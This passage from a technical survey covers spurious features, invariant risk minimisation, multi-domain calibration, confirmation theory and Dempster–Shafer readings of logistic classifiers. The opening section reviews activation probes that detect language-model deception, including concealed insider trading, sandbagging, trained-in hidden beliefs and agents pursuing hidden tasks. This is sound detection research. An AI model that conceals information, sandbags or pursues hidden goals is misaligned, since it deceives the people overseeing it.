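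Whether a probe should flag a response also depends on what counts as deception. Von Klinski and colleagues want a probe to flag flat-earth claims even when a user asked the model to play a flat-earther, because readers see the same falsehood either way. But Natarajan and colleagues count a flag on harmless fiction as a false positive.

### Choosing better directions and examples

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to remove superficial cues without data from the new setting. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on reports that concealed insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They split the activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the training examples vary most, and asked a language model to describe each component from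 the examples at its two extremes. The language model then rated how likely each component was to be useful in other settings, and Yoo and Skapars retrained the probe on the 19 highest-rated components.

| Components used | AUC, insider trading reports | AUC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with labelled examples from the new setting | 0.929 | 0.832 |

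The last row shows that the role-play data were enough to train a good probe once someone had picked the right components. The components the original probe relied on most were no better than the full activations, and they appeared to encode surface features of the role-play scenarios. Descriptions recovered 78% of the possible gain on the trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. The study covers only one model and one training set.

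Developers may also have very few confirmed cases of deception. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers with between one and ten positive examples. Using all the negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty), instead of only as many negatives as positives, raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the advantage almost disappeared.

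This is probably because a large set of negative examples will include common features that the positive examples share by chance. If three spam emails all happen to contain a greeting, three other emails may all lack one, but some of 1,750 will have one. Negative examples help less when the positive ones all share a rare feature, such as the same sender. In line with this, the extra negative examples did not consistently help when the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages.

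They also had a language model write more spam. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but multiplying it by ten or twenty made the probes worse. The researchers suspect that the probes were learning the language model's style.

Hollinsworth and colleagues instead collected 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, half honest and half deceptive, and controlled for length and number of messages. This variety should help because a spurious cue is less likely to hold in every source. They tested the probes on AI agents that sometimes pursued a hidden task, and performance kept improving with more training data, up to the full set. But even the smallest training sets drew on all 28 sources, so the result shows that more examples help, not whether more sources do.

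Probes have had mixed success on lies that developers train into a model. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a belief or habit, and the accuracy of a standard instruction-pair probe fell from 85% on ordinary prompted lies to 52%, close to guessing. Replacing the probe's training data with the more varied data of Natarajan and colleagues did not help, even on prompted lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested seven models of this kind and one of their own, and reached AUCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. Their probes used broader data but also combined many layers and tokens, so the data may not be the main reason for these results. Asking each model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" worked about as well, with a median AUC of 0.913 compared with the probe's 0.908.

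## Several training environments and the value of varied evidence

Deception probes trained on several styles did better on new styles, probably because a cue that holds in one style often fails in another. If a developer simply pools the data, the classifier may or may not learn from these differences. The developer can instead record which environment each example came from and look for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. This doesn't require group labels or identifying the spurious feature.

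### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this idea on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The classifier has to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random, so even a classifier that reads every digit correctly is right only 75% of the time. They then gave each label its own colour, except in 10% of the images in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label better than the digit does in training, but is usually wrong in the test.

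Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce each image to two cues, the label that the digit suggests and the label that the colour suggests. The best classifier for the pooled training data then follows from Bayes' rule:

| Cues | Classifier's answer | Its confidence | Actually right, 10% exceptions | Actually right, 20% exceptions | Actually right, test |
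|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agree | the shared label | 94% | 96% | 92% | 25% |
| disagree | the colour's label | 65% | 75% | 57% | 4% |

The digit shifts the log-odds by 1.1 in all three environments. The colour shifts them by 2.2 in the first, 1.4 in the second and −2.2 in the test environment. A classifier that uses only the digit is right 75% of the time in all three.

### Invariant Risk Minimization

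Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) treats a classifier as two parts. A representation Φ extracts features from the input, and a final classifier w turns them into a prediction. The objective is to

minimise Σ_e L_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, provided that w is the best classifier for Φ in every environment e,

where L_e is the average loss in environment e. If Φ keeps the colour, the best w differs between the two training environments, which violates the condition. If Φ keeps only the digit, the same w is best in both.

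Enforcing this condition means solving one optimisation problem inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. Their practical version, IRMv1, minimises

Σ_e [ L_e(f) + λ · (slope of L_e(w·f) at w = 1)² ],

where f is the classifier's score and w is now a single number that multiplies every score. The slope is zero if neither stretching nor shrinking all the scores would lower the loss in that environment. The pooled classifier in the table fails this check, because its scores are too small for the first environment and too large for the second.

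Ordinary training (ERM) reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only grey images reached 73.0% in the test environment, so IRMv1 had removed most of the reliance on colour.

### Three criticisms of IRM

The penalty in IRMv1 checks one average per environment, and errors can cancel out in an average. Kamath and colleagues show this with a version in which only 10% of the labels are flipped and the colour has 20% and 25% exceptions. The digit is now the stronger cue, so every classifier they compare follows it, and the colour affects only the confidence. As λ grows, the best solution for IRMv1 approaches this one (converted here from the paper's scale to probabilities):

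| Cues | Confidence in the digit's label | Correct value, 20% exceptions | Correct value, 25% exceptions | Correct value, 90% exceptions (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agree | 97.8% | 97.3% | 96.4% | 50.0% |
| disagree | 64.7% | 69.2% | 75.0% | 98.8% |

In both training environments this classifier is too confident when the cues agree and not confident enough when they disagree. The two errors cancel exactly, so the penalty is zero. In the test environment its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for a classifier that uses only the digit. Adding training environments doesn't help if the colour has fewer than 28% exceptions in each. But when Kamath and colleagues trained actual networks on this version, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM.

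IRM can also fail when there are too few environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied normally distributed features and linear classifiers. They proved that the full IRM objective, without the shortcut of IRMv1, finds the classifier that uses only core features if and only if there are more environments than spurious features.

For example, suppose the training data come from two hospitals and contain two spurious cues. In the first hospital, the averages for ill and healthy patients differ by 2 on the first cue and by 1 on the second. In the second hospital, they differ by 1 and 2. All variances are equal. The difference on each cue changes between the hospitals, but the difference on their sum is 3 in both. A classifier that uses the sum meets IRM's condition and has a lower training loss than one that uses only core features,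 so IRM selects it. Adding a third hospital where both cues differ by 3 would rule this classifier out, because the difference on the sum would be 6 there.

Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a non-linear classifier that ignores the spurious features wherever there are training data and uses them everywhere else. Its penalty is almost zero, yet in a sufficiently different environment it behaves like a classifier from ERM. They proved that such a solution exists and scores well on the objective, but not that training would find it.

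The third problem is choosing λ and the other settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine training methods on seven image collections, which took 45,900 networks. Both had also worked on the original IRM paper. With settings chosen on validation data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and the best method 67.2%. For Colored MNIST, they used each of the three environments in turn as the test and averaged the results:

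| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| One training environment left out at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM has a clear advantage only in the last row, where the developer already has labelled data from the new environment. Kamath and colleagues point out that the original IRM experiment also used the test environment to choose settings. A λ high enough to suppress the model's reliance on colour lowers training accuracy, so a developer who chooses λ by accuracy in the training environments will reject it.

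### Calibration in every environment

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, propose a different check, which is whether a classifier's probabilities are accurate in each environment separately. Suppose a classifier gives a group of patients a 90% probability of being ill. If 85% of such patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier is probably relying on a cue whose relationship to illness differs between the hospitals. Pooling equal numbers of these patients from both hospitals would hide the problem, because 90% of the pooled patients would be ill.

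Their definition applies the ordinary one to each environment separately. A classifier f is calibrated in every training environment if

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = α, environment e) = α

for every environment e and every score α that f gives there. A weaker property is invariance, which requires only that this probability be the same in every environment, whatever its value.

A lemma shows that a classifier calibrated in every environment is also invariant, since the probability of a positive label given a score of α equals α everywhere. Conversely, if a classifier f is invariant, some function g of its score is calibrated in every environment, and the mean squared error of g(f(X)) is no higher than that of f(X) in any of them. For example, if in both hospitals 80% of the patients with a score of 0.9 are ill, g turns 0.9 into 0.8.

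If we treat the score itself as the representation Φ, invariance is the same as IRM's original condition, but the two methods check it differently. Calibration has to hold at each score separately, so the classifier that wrongly passes IRMv1's check would fail this one. Its 97.8% is too high and its 64.7% is too low, and the two errors cannot cancel out.

Calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful. On Colored MNIST, a classifier that answers "50%" for every image is perfectly calibrated in all three environments, so a developer also has to require accuracy.

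### The theorem on linear classifiers

Wald and colleagues also prove how many environments are enough in a simple case. The label is 1 with the same probability in every environment, and the core features follow a normal distribution for each class that is also the same in every environment. For the d spurious features, environment i has its own vector μ_i of differences between the class averages and its own covariance matrix Σ_i. If a linear classifier is calibrated in more than 2d environments "in general position", its weights on all the spurious features are zero, so it is also calibrated in every other environment of this kind.

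The reason is visible in the score s, the weighted sum of the features. In environment i, the correct log-odds for a patient with score s are

(m_i / v_i) · s + constant,

where m_i is the difference between the average scores of the two classes and v_i is the variance of the score within a class. One formula for the probability can be right everywhere only if m_i/v_i is the same in every environment.

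Take a single spurious cue, independent of the core features within each class:

| Hospital | Difference between class averages | Variance within a class | Correct weight on the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The cue behaves differently in A and B, but the two changes offset each other, so a classifier that gives the cue a weight of 1 is calibrated in both hospitals and would pass the test. That classifier fails in C, and zero is the only weight that works in all three hospitals.

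General position excludes coincidences like the one between A and B. It requires that, for every non-zero vector x, the k points Σ_i x + μ_i do not all lie in one plane of dimension d − 1. With one cue, the k numbers must not all be equal. For x = −1, A and B both give 0, so these two hospitals alone are not in general position. C gives −1, so with C included the numbers are not all equal. Such coincidences have probability zero if the hospitals' parameters vary freely. Real hospitals may come close to such a coincidence, for instance because they buy the same machines.

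For regression, Wald and colleagues prove a similar result in which some features are causes of the outcome. Both results assume linear models and unlimited data, and Wald and colleagues regard them more as motivation for their methods than as justification. The results can also require many environments. In the NIH chest X-rays described earlier, an average of 36 image regions were each enough to identify the hospital. If each counted as one spurious feature, the theorem would require at least 73 hospitals. Two environments can be enough in simpler problems, though. Kamath and colleagues prove that, with any two different environments of the two-cue kind, the only invariant classifiers are the one that uses the digit and the one that always gives the same answer.

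### When the disease rate differs

The assumption of a constant label rate is important. In an invented example, a shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in every hospital. If half the patients in hospital A are ill, a patient there with a shadow has a 90% chance of being ill. If a tenth of the patients in hospital B are ill, the chance is 50%. A classifier that looks only at the shadow cannot be calibrated in both hospitals, even though the shadow is a core feature and is equally common among ill patients, and among healthy ones, in both.

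A classifier that also recognises the hospital, say from a metal token, can output 90% at hospital A and 50% at hospital B and be calibrated at both. Requiring calibration at every hospital would therefore push training towards using the token. The pneumonia study was close to this situation, since the disease was far more common at one hospital than at the other.

Wald and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the environment does not affect the label directly. Disease rates may still differ between hospitals because of a cause included in the classifier's input, such as smoking, as long as a smoker's risk is the same at every hospital. Where the assumption fails, a developer could weight the examples so that every hospital has the same disease rate before checking calibration.

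### Experiments with multi-domain calibration

Wald and colleagues turned the idea into three methods. In the simplest, the developer takes the trained models that are accurate enough on validation data from the training environments and picks the one with the lowest average calibration error across those environments. They trained 300 networks on Colored MNIST, using three training methods, and found that this error had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in the test environment, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. This way of choosing a model is directly relevant to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's objection because it needs no data from the test environment.

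The second method recalibrates a trained classifier with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with a new one but never reverses the order of two scores. A "naive" version fits the data pooled from all environments, while a "robust" version minimises the squared error in whichever environment has the highest error.

The third, Calibration Loss Over Environments (CLOvE), adds a penalty during training. For m examples from one environment, the penalty is

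(1/m²) Σ_ij (c_i − p_i)(c_j − p_j) k(p_i, p_j),

where p_i is the confidence on example i, c_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and k is larger for pairs with similar confidence. If the classifier is overconfident on many examples with confidence near 90%, the products for these pairs are mostly positive and the penalty grows. CLOvE adds up the penalties of all the environments.

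The researchers tested these methods on WILDS, a benchmark of data from different real sources. The table shows accuracy for networks that began with ERM, averaged over four runs:

| Task | No calibration | Naive | Robust | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images, worst new region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Tumours in tissue samples, new hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
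| Toxic online comments, by demographic group | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

The gain on satellite images is the most convincing because it is far larger than the variation between runs, and the naive version, which ignores the environments, achieved almost none of it. The tissue result is less certain because the uncalibrated networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points.

In the two tasks with only two classes, much of the improvement has little to do with spurious features. Isotonic regression keeps the order of the scores, so it can change answers only by moving the threshold between the classes. A network that ranks comments by whether they mention a minority will still rank them that way afterwards. Yet naive recalibration accounts for 13 of the 17 points that CLOvE gained on comments and for half its gain on tissue. Only the remainder could reflect a change in which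 features the network uses, and Wald and colleagues did not measure such a change directly.

### The variety-of-evidence thesis

Philosophers of science have long discussed a similar question in confirmation theory, the study of how evidence supports hypotheses. The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. For example, measuring the speed of light with two different clocks should be more convincing than measuring it twice with the same clock.

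Bayesians can derive the value of varied evidence from the possibility that an instrument is broken. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of 50%. An instrument has an 80% chance of working perfectly, a 10% chance of being stuck on "true" and a 10% chance of being stuck on "false". A positive report has a 90% chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false, so it raises the probability of the hypothesis to 90%. A second positive report from the same instrument adds nothing, since a working instrument and one stuck on "true" would both give the same report again. A positive report from a second, independent instrument raises the probability to 98.8%.

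The argument depends on what an unreliable source does. In 2002 Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a model in which an unreliable source answers at random. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, gives the condition under which one source then beats two:

2(1 − a)(1 − ρ) > 1,

where ρ is the probability that a source is reliable and a is the probability that an unreliable source gives a positive report. If both are 0.2 and the prior is 50%, two positive reports from one source raise the hypothesis to 87.9%, while one report from each of two sources raises it only to 83.5%. A random source rarely gives two positive reports in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the source is reliable. The probability of that rises from 20% to 76%, compared with 46% for each of the two separate sources.

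In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) replaced the random source with a stuck one, as in the example above. Two fully independent sources then always confirm more strongly than one. But Claveau found that making two sources gradually more independent could sometimes weaken confirmation.

### A counterexample with a credible source

Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, kept the stuck sources but added a second kind of variety. Scientists usually test a hypothesis through its consequences, and two reports can concern the same consequence or different ones. In one of their examples, the hypothesis has a prior probability of 50%. Each consequence has a 33% chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. A single laboratory checks the consequences. It has a 75% chance of being reliable. If it is unreliable,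 it has a 33% chance of always reporting "yes", so the overall probability that it is stuck on "yes" is 0.25 × 0.33 = 0.0825.

If the laboratory reports "yes" twice about the same consequence, the probabilities of these reports are:

- if the hypothesis is true: 0.75 × 0.33 + 0.0825 = 0.330
- if it is false: 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.0825 = 0.090

The hypothesis rises to 0.330/(0.330 + 0.090) = 79%. If the two reports concern different consequences, both of which must occur for a reliable laboratory to report them, the probabilities are:

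- if the hypothesis is true: 0.75 × 0.33² + 0.0825 = 0.164
- if it is false: 0.75 × 0.01² + 0.0825 = 0.083

The probability of the hypothesis then rises only to 67%. It was 79% after the first "yes", so the second, more varied report lowered it. Each consequence is unlikely even if the hypothesis is true, so two "yes" reports are stronger evidence than one that the laboratory always answers "yes". The probability of a laboratory like this rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second.

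Such reversals happen only when a consequence is more specific than sensitive, meaning that it is more likely to be absent when the hypothesis is false than to be present when the hypothesis is true. Claveau and Grenier cite a review in which this pattern was the more common one among medical screening tests. With one shared laboratory, testing the same consequence twice was better in 28% of the possible combinations of probabilities. They conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

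### How far the thesis can be defended

Landes defends the thesis against one of these objections, Claveau's finding about degrees of independence. Claveau's measure of partial independence sometimes implies negative probabilities, such as −0.03% for one combination of a reliable and a stuck source. Landes replaces it with a measure that varies linearly between full dependence and full independence. With this measure, more independence always strengthens confirmation in Claveau's model. The defence does not cover cases where one random source is better than two, and Landes says the thesis is not vindicated.

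Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, found further cases where the thesis fails, using a model meant to be closer to medical research. In this model, even reliable studies make errors, and a biased study, perhaps a commercially sponsored one, gives positive results more often but not always. Evidence from one source is stronger than evidence from two if the ratio of true positives to false positives is higher for the biased study than for the reliable one.

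Suppose a reliable study detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports a non-existent one 5% of the time, a ratio of 16. A biased study that detects every real effect has a higher ratio if its false-positive rate is below 6.25%. Repeating the same study is then a better choice than using two separate sources, whatever the probability of bias. The advantage can be very small. With a false-positive rate of 6% and even odds of bias, two positive results favour the hypothesis by 269 to 1 if they come from one source and 268 to 1 if they come from two.

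### Environments as sources of evidence

The two models of unreliability correspond to two origins of spurious correlations. A chance correlation resembles the random source. Another sample from the same hospital will probably not repeat it, so more data from that hospital is a good test. A correlation caused by the hospital's machines resembles the stuck source, which gives the same report every time. Only data from a hospital where the correlation differs can expose it.

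In both literatures, therefore, the number of sources matters less than whether they share their errors. If we added a hundred hospitals where the cue's difference and variance are equal, as in A and B above, the unstable classifier would still be calibrated in all of them. If both training environments of Colored MNIST had 15% exceptions, the classifier that follows the colour would be perfectly calibrated in each. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point about splitting one dataset at random, which produces two environments with the same distribution. Claveau and Grenier give the example of a warm year in the Canadian Prairies and in Eastern Europe. El Niño can cause both, so they may not be separate signs of climate change.

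The analogy with the variety-of-evidence thesis is limited. The thesis concerns how much agreement between sources should raise the probability of a hypothesis, whereas invariance methods use disagreement between environments to eliminate cues, which usually makes the classifier less confident. On Colored MNIST, confidence falls from 94% to 75% on the training images where digit and colour agree.

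The counterexamples to the thesis also have no direct counterpart in Wald and colleagues' theorem. They arise because a report changes the probability that its source is reliable, whereas the theorem assumes that the data from every environment are reliable. Under its assumptions, adding an environment can rule out more classifiers that use spurious features, but never the classifier that uses the core features correctly.

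With real data, sampling error may rule out that classifier. Kamath and colleagues simulated such error in three environments like those of Colored MNIST by flipping 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% of the labels. Only a classifier that gives every image the same answer then met an exact version of the IRMv1 condition. A moderate penalty allows such small differences, but it also allows a classifier to use a spurious feature whose correlation with the label varies just as little.

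## Weights of evidence inside a logistic classifier

The variety-of-evidence thesis is about several pieces of evidence together, but confirmation theory also has measures of how strongly a single observation supports a hypothesis. These measures apply directly to a classifier. For example, the hypothesis could be that a picture shows a camel, and the observations could be features such as the animal's outline and the ground behind it.

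The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) separates two senses of "confirm". Evidence may leave a hypothesis with a high probability, or it may merely raise the probability. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a positive test is 19 times as likely in an ill person as in a healthy one. A positive result then raises the probability of the disease from 0.1% to 1.9%. The result strongly confirms the disease in the second sense, though the patient is probably healthy. A classifier's confidence corresponds to the first sense, so a developer who wants to know how much one cue contributed to it needs a measure of confirmation in the second sense.

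Good's weight of evidence is such a measure. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, it is

W(H : E) = ln [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)].

Good's *Weight of Evidence* states that "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence" equals final log-odds. Sand is 19 times as common behind camels as behind cows, so its weight of evidence for a camel is ln 19 = 2.94. Alan Turing added up such weights, measured in decibans, to break the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War. Sand's weight is about 13 decibans, and Good estimates that one deciban is roughly the smallest weight people can perceive.

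Philosophers have proposed other measures, such as the increase in the hypothesis's probability. Good objects that this measure treats a rise from 50% to 75% the same as a rise from 75% to 100%, although the second brings certainty. The measures also treat independent evidence differently. Suppose two pieces of evidence are independent both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. It seems reasonable that the second should count the same whether or not one already has the first. Given two basic assumptions about confirmation, only measures that rise with the likelihood ratio, as Good's does, have this property.

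Without that independence, the general formula is

W(H : E₁ and E₂) = W(H : E₁) + W(H : E₂ given E₁).

The second term is the weight that E₂ adds for someone who already knows E₁. *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (Good, 2003) points out that using the same evidence twice adds nothing. If E₂ repeats E₁, then E₂ is certain under both hypotheses given E₁, so its weight is ln(1/1) = 0.

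### Counting the same evidence ten times

Suppose a program cuts the background of each picture into ten patches, and all ten always show the same ground. Ten patches of sand are then together one piece of evidence, with a weight of 2.94. A naive Bayes classifier treats features as independent within each class, so it adds 2.94 for each patch and gets 29.4.

On the original camel collection, counting the ground repeatedly doesn't change the classifier's answers, because it already followed the ground. It is still right 95% of the time. But where the ground is misleading, it usually gives the correct class a probability of roughly one in a trillion. Its average loss is 1.38, compared with 0.12 if it counts the ground once and 0.69 if it answers "50%" to every picture. *Over Confidence in Naive Bayes* (2017) describes the effect of a single repetition, where every feature appears twice. If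 the classes start out equally probable, the log-odds double, so a confidence of 90% becomes 98.8% without any new information.

Double counting can also produce wrong answers. Langley and Sage (2013), in *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers*, describe a task with three features, where the correct class is A if at least two are present and B otherwise. Naive Bayes can learn this task perfectly. But if a fourth feature copies the first, naive Bayes misclassifies one of the eight possible combinations, no matter how many examples it is trained on. When all combinations are equally common, the first feature and its copy together weigh as much as the other two. The classifier then gives both classes equal probability when only the first feature and its copy are present (correct class B) and when only those two are missing (correct class A), so any fixed tie-breaking rule gets one of these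 cases wrong.

Langley and Sage's remedy is to add features one at a time and stop when the next one would lower accuracy on the training data. This was clearly more accurate than ordinary naive Bayes on three of six datasets and about as accurate on the other three. But on the camel collection it would keep all ten background patches, because the extra copies leave accuracy unchanged at 95%. The procedure checks only accuracy, so it doesn't correct double counting that affects only confidence.

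Logistic regression fits the weights of all features together. Terner, Petersen and Wang (2025), in *Discriminative classification with generative features*, show how this relates to naive Bayes. They compute the weight of evidence z for each of p features and use these weights as the inputs of a logistic regression:

log-odds = α₀ + α₁z₁ + … + α_p z_p.

Naive Bayes is the special case in which the coefficients α₁ to α_p all equal 1. With ten identical patches, the fitted coefficients sum to 1, so the ground contributes 2.94 again. In simulations with 32 features, Terner and colleagues' method had the lowest error of the three once there was enough training data, although naive Bayes could be better with small samples.

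Joint fitting doesn't determine how to divide the weight among the ten copies. A coefficient of 0.1 for each patch gives the same outputs on the training pictures as a coefficient of 1 for one patch and 0 for the others. The two sets of coefficients produce different outputs for a new picture in which that one patch shows grass and the other nine show sand.

Joint fitting also corrects only for overlap between cues. It gives the ground a weight of 2.94 because that weight is correct for pictures from the original source, so the classifier still mistakes every camel on grass for a cow.

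### The balance and the amount of evidence

A classifier may give a probability of 50% because it has found nothing relevant, or because it has found strong cues on both sides. John Maynard Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, distinguished the balance of the evidence from its amount, which he called the "weight" of an argument. He wrote that, metaphorically, weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, while probability measures the difference. Good's weight measures the balance instead.

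Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, explains the idea with an example from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A bag holds red and black beans in an unknown proportion. If half the beans in a sample are red, the natural estimate for the bag is one half, whether the sample contains two beans or 1,000. But the larger sample is a much better basis for that estimate.

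Peden argues that relevant evidence can reduce weight, whereas Keynes assumed that it always adds weight. In Peden's example, an urn contains 100 tickets, of which 10 are blue, so a random ticket has a 10% chance of being blue. You then learn that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where the share of blue tickets is somewhere between 20% and 100%. This evidence is relevant, but it makes your estimate vaguer. Peden defends Henry Kyburg's measure of weight, which is 1 minus the width of the range of possible probabilities. In this example it falls from 1 to 0.2.

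A developer who learns that a picture comes from a zoo is in a similar position. The information is relevant, but it replaces a known relationship between ground and species with an unknown one. An ordinary classifier cannot represent this change because it outputs only a single probability.

Keynes's distinction could be useful for classifiers, though he doubted that it had much practical significance. If there is little evidence, another picture may help, while a conflict between strong cues suggests that one of them is misleading.

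### A logistic classifier in Dempster–Shafer theory

Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, tracks both the balance and the amount of evidence. Each piece of evidence has a total "mass" of 1. With two classes, some of the mass may go to "camel", some to "cow", and the rest stays uncommitted. Uncommitted mass represents the absence of evidence, so it is not divided between the classes.

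Suppose a piece of evidence commits a mass of s to one class and leaves 1 − s uncommitted. Shafer's weight of evidence is then

w = −ln(1 − s).

A weight of 0 commits no belief, and a weight of 3 commits 95%. Unlike Good's weight, Shafer's is never negative, so evidence against "camel" counts as a positive weight for "cow".

Dempster's rule combines independent pieces of evidence by multiplying their masses. Suppose one piece supports "camel" with a weight of 3 and another supports "cow" with a weight of 3. Each commits 0.950 and leaves 0.050 uncommitted, which gives four products:

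- "camel" and "cow" together: 0.950 × 0.950 = 0.903
- "camel" and uncommitted: 0.950 × 0.050 = 0.047
- uncommitted and "cow": 0.050 × 0.950 = 0.047
- uncommitted and uncommitted: 0.050 × 0.050 = 0.0025

The animal cannot be both a camel and a cow, so the first product measures the conflict between the two pieces of evidence. The rule discards it and divides the other products by their sum, 0.097, so that they add up to 1. The result is 0.49 for each class and 0.03 uncommitted.

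Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, shows that any logistic classifier can be read as doing this calculation. The contribution of each feature to the log-odds becomes a Shafer weight for one class if it is positive and for the other if it is negative. Let w⁺ be the total weight for "camel" and w⁻ the total weight for "cow". The plausibility of a class is the mass committed to it plus the uncommitted mass. If we rescale the two plausibilities so that they add up to 1, the value for "camel" is

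1 / (1 + e^(−(w⁺ − w⁻))),

which is exactly the probability that the logistic classifier gives. The same holds for the last layer of a neural network, and Denœux extends the result to more than two classes.

The probability depends only on the difference w⁺ − w⁻, while the uncommitted mass falls as the sum w⁺ + w⁻ grows. The two quantities therefore match Keynes's metaphor closely. The table applies this to the earlier camel calculation.

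| Evidence | Weight for camel | Weight for cow | Probability of camel | Uncommitted mass | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Equal weights on both sides | 3 | 3 | 50% | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Camel-like outline on sand | 5.14 | 0 | 99.4% | 0.006 | 0 |
| Camel-like outline on grass | 2.20 | 2.94 | 32% | 0.04 | 0.84 |

Dempster's rule doesn't prevent double counting. Shafer's weights add just as Good's do, and the rule requires the pieces of evidence to be independent. Ten patches of sand would again have a total weight of 29.4 if a developer treated them as independent.

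### What training leaves undetermined

The masses are an interpretation of the classifier, and training does not fully determine them. If we write 1 for a camel-like outline and for sand, and 0 for a cow-like outline and for grass, the camel classifier computes

log-odds = 4.39 × outline + 5.89 × ground − 5.14.

To find each feature's weight, we have to divide the constant −5.14 between the outline and the ground. Assigning −2.20 to the outline and −2.94 to the ground gives the weights in the table. Assigning them −4.39 and −0.75 instead gives a camel-like outline a weight of 0 and grass a weight of 0.75 for "cow". The probability is still 32%, but the conflict falls from 0.84 to zero.

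*What to Expect of Classifiers?* (2019) describes the same freedom in terms of naive Bayes models, many of which match any given logistic regression. The coefficient of 5.89 fits a world where sand is behind 95% of camels and 5% of cows. It also fits one where sand is behind 50% of camels and 0.3% of cows, if the two species are not equally common there. Sand is much stronger evidence in the second world, and grass much weaker.

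Denœux chooses the division that minimises the sum of the squared weights over the training data, so as not to assume more evidence than necessary. In the camel collection, where both species and both kinds of ground are equally common, this gives the weights in the table. Denœux adds that ordinary regularisation roughly follows the same principle, because it also keeps weights small. But a ridge penalty can shift weight onto a spurious feature, as in the earlier example, so smaller weights are not always safer.

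### Conflict as a reason to abstain

Denœux also uses the masses to decide when a classifier should abstain. The classifier names a class only if the mass committed to that class is at least as large as the plausibility of the other. Denœux tested this rule on 462 South African men, using age and cholesterol to predict who had had a heart attack. Without abstaining, the classifier misclassified 31.4% of the men. With the rule, it abstained on 42.2% and misclassified 12.0%, which is 21% of those it still classified.

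However, the rule helped only the men without a heart attack. Their error rate fell from 16% to 5% of those classified, while the rate among men who had had a heart attack rose from 60% to 73%. Abstaining also sometimes widened the gap between groups on Waterbirds and similar datasets.

Denœux's rule also responds more to missing evidence than to conflict. If all the evidence favours one class, the classifier abstains until its confidence reaches 67%, but if there is strong evidence on both sides, it abstains only when its confidence is very close to 50%. For a camel-like outline on grass, the mass committed to "cow" is 0.67 and the plausibility of "camel" is 0.33, so the classifier answers "cow" despite the conflict of 0.84.

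A developer could instead set a limit on the conflict itself, say 0.8. The camel classifier would then abstain whenever outline and ground disagree, which happens in 14% of the original pictures and half of the zoo pictures. Its accuracy on the remaining zoo pictures would be 90%, compared with 50% on all zoo pictures. In this simple example, however, a limit on ordinary confidence could exclude the same pictures, because confidence is 68% when the cues disagree and 99.4% when they agree.

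Measuring conflict can help when a spurious cue is so strong that a confidence limit would miss the mistake. If grass had a weight of 6, the classifier would be 98% confident that a camel on grass was a cow, but the conflict would still be 0.89. The experiments in Denœux's paper do not test this possible use of the result. In a real network, one feature of the last layer may respond to both the bird and the background, which could hide the conflict between them.

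Conflict also doesn't help when a spurious cue agrees with the core feature. A camel-like outline on sand produces zero conflict, so the developer gets no warning that the classifier is overconfident about such pictures in the zoo.

### Discounting the background

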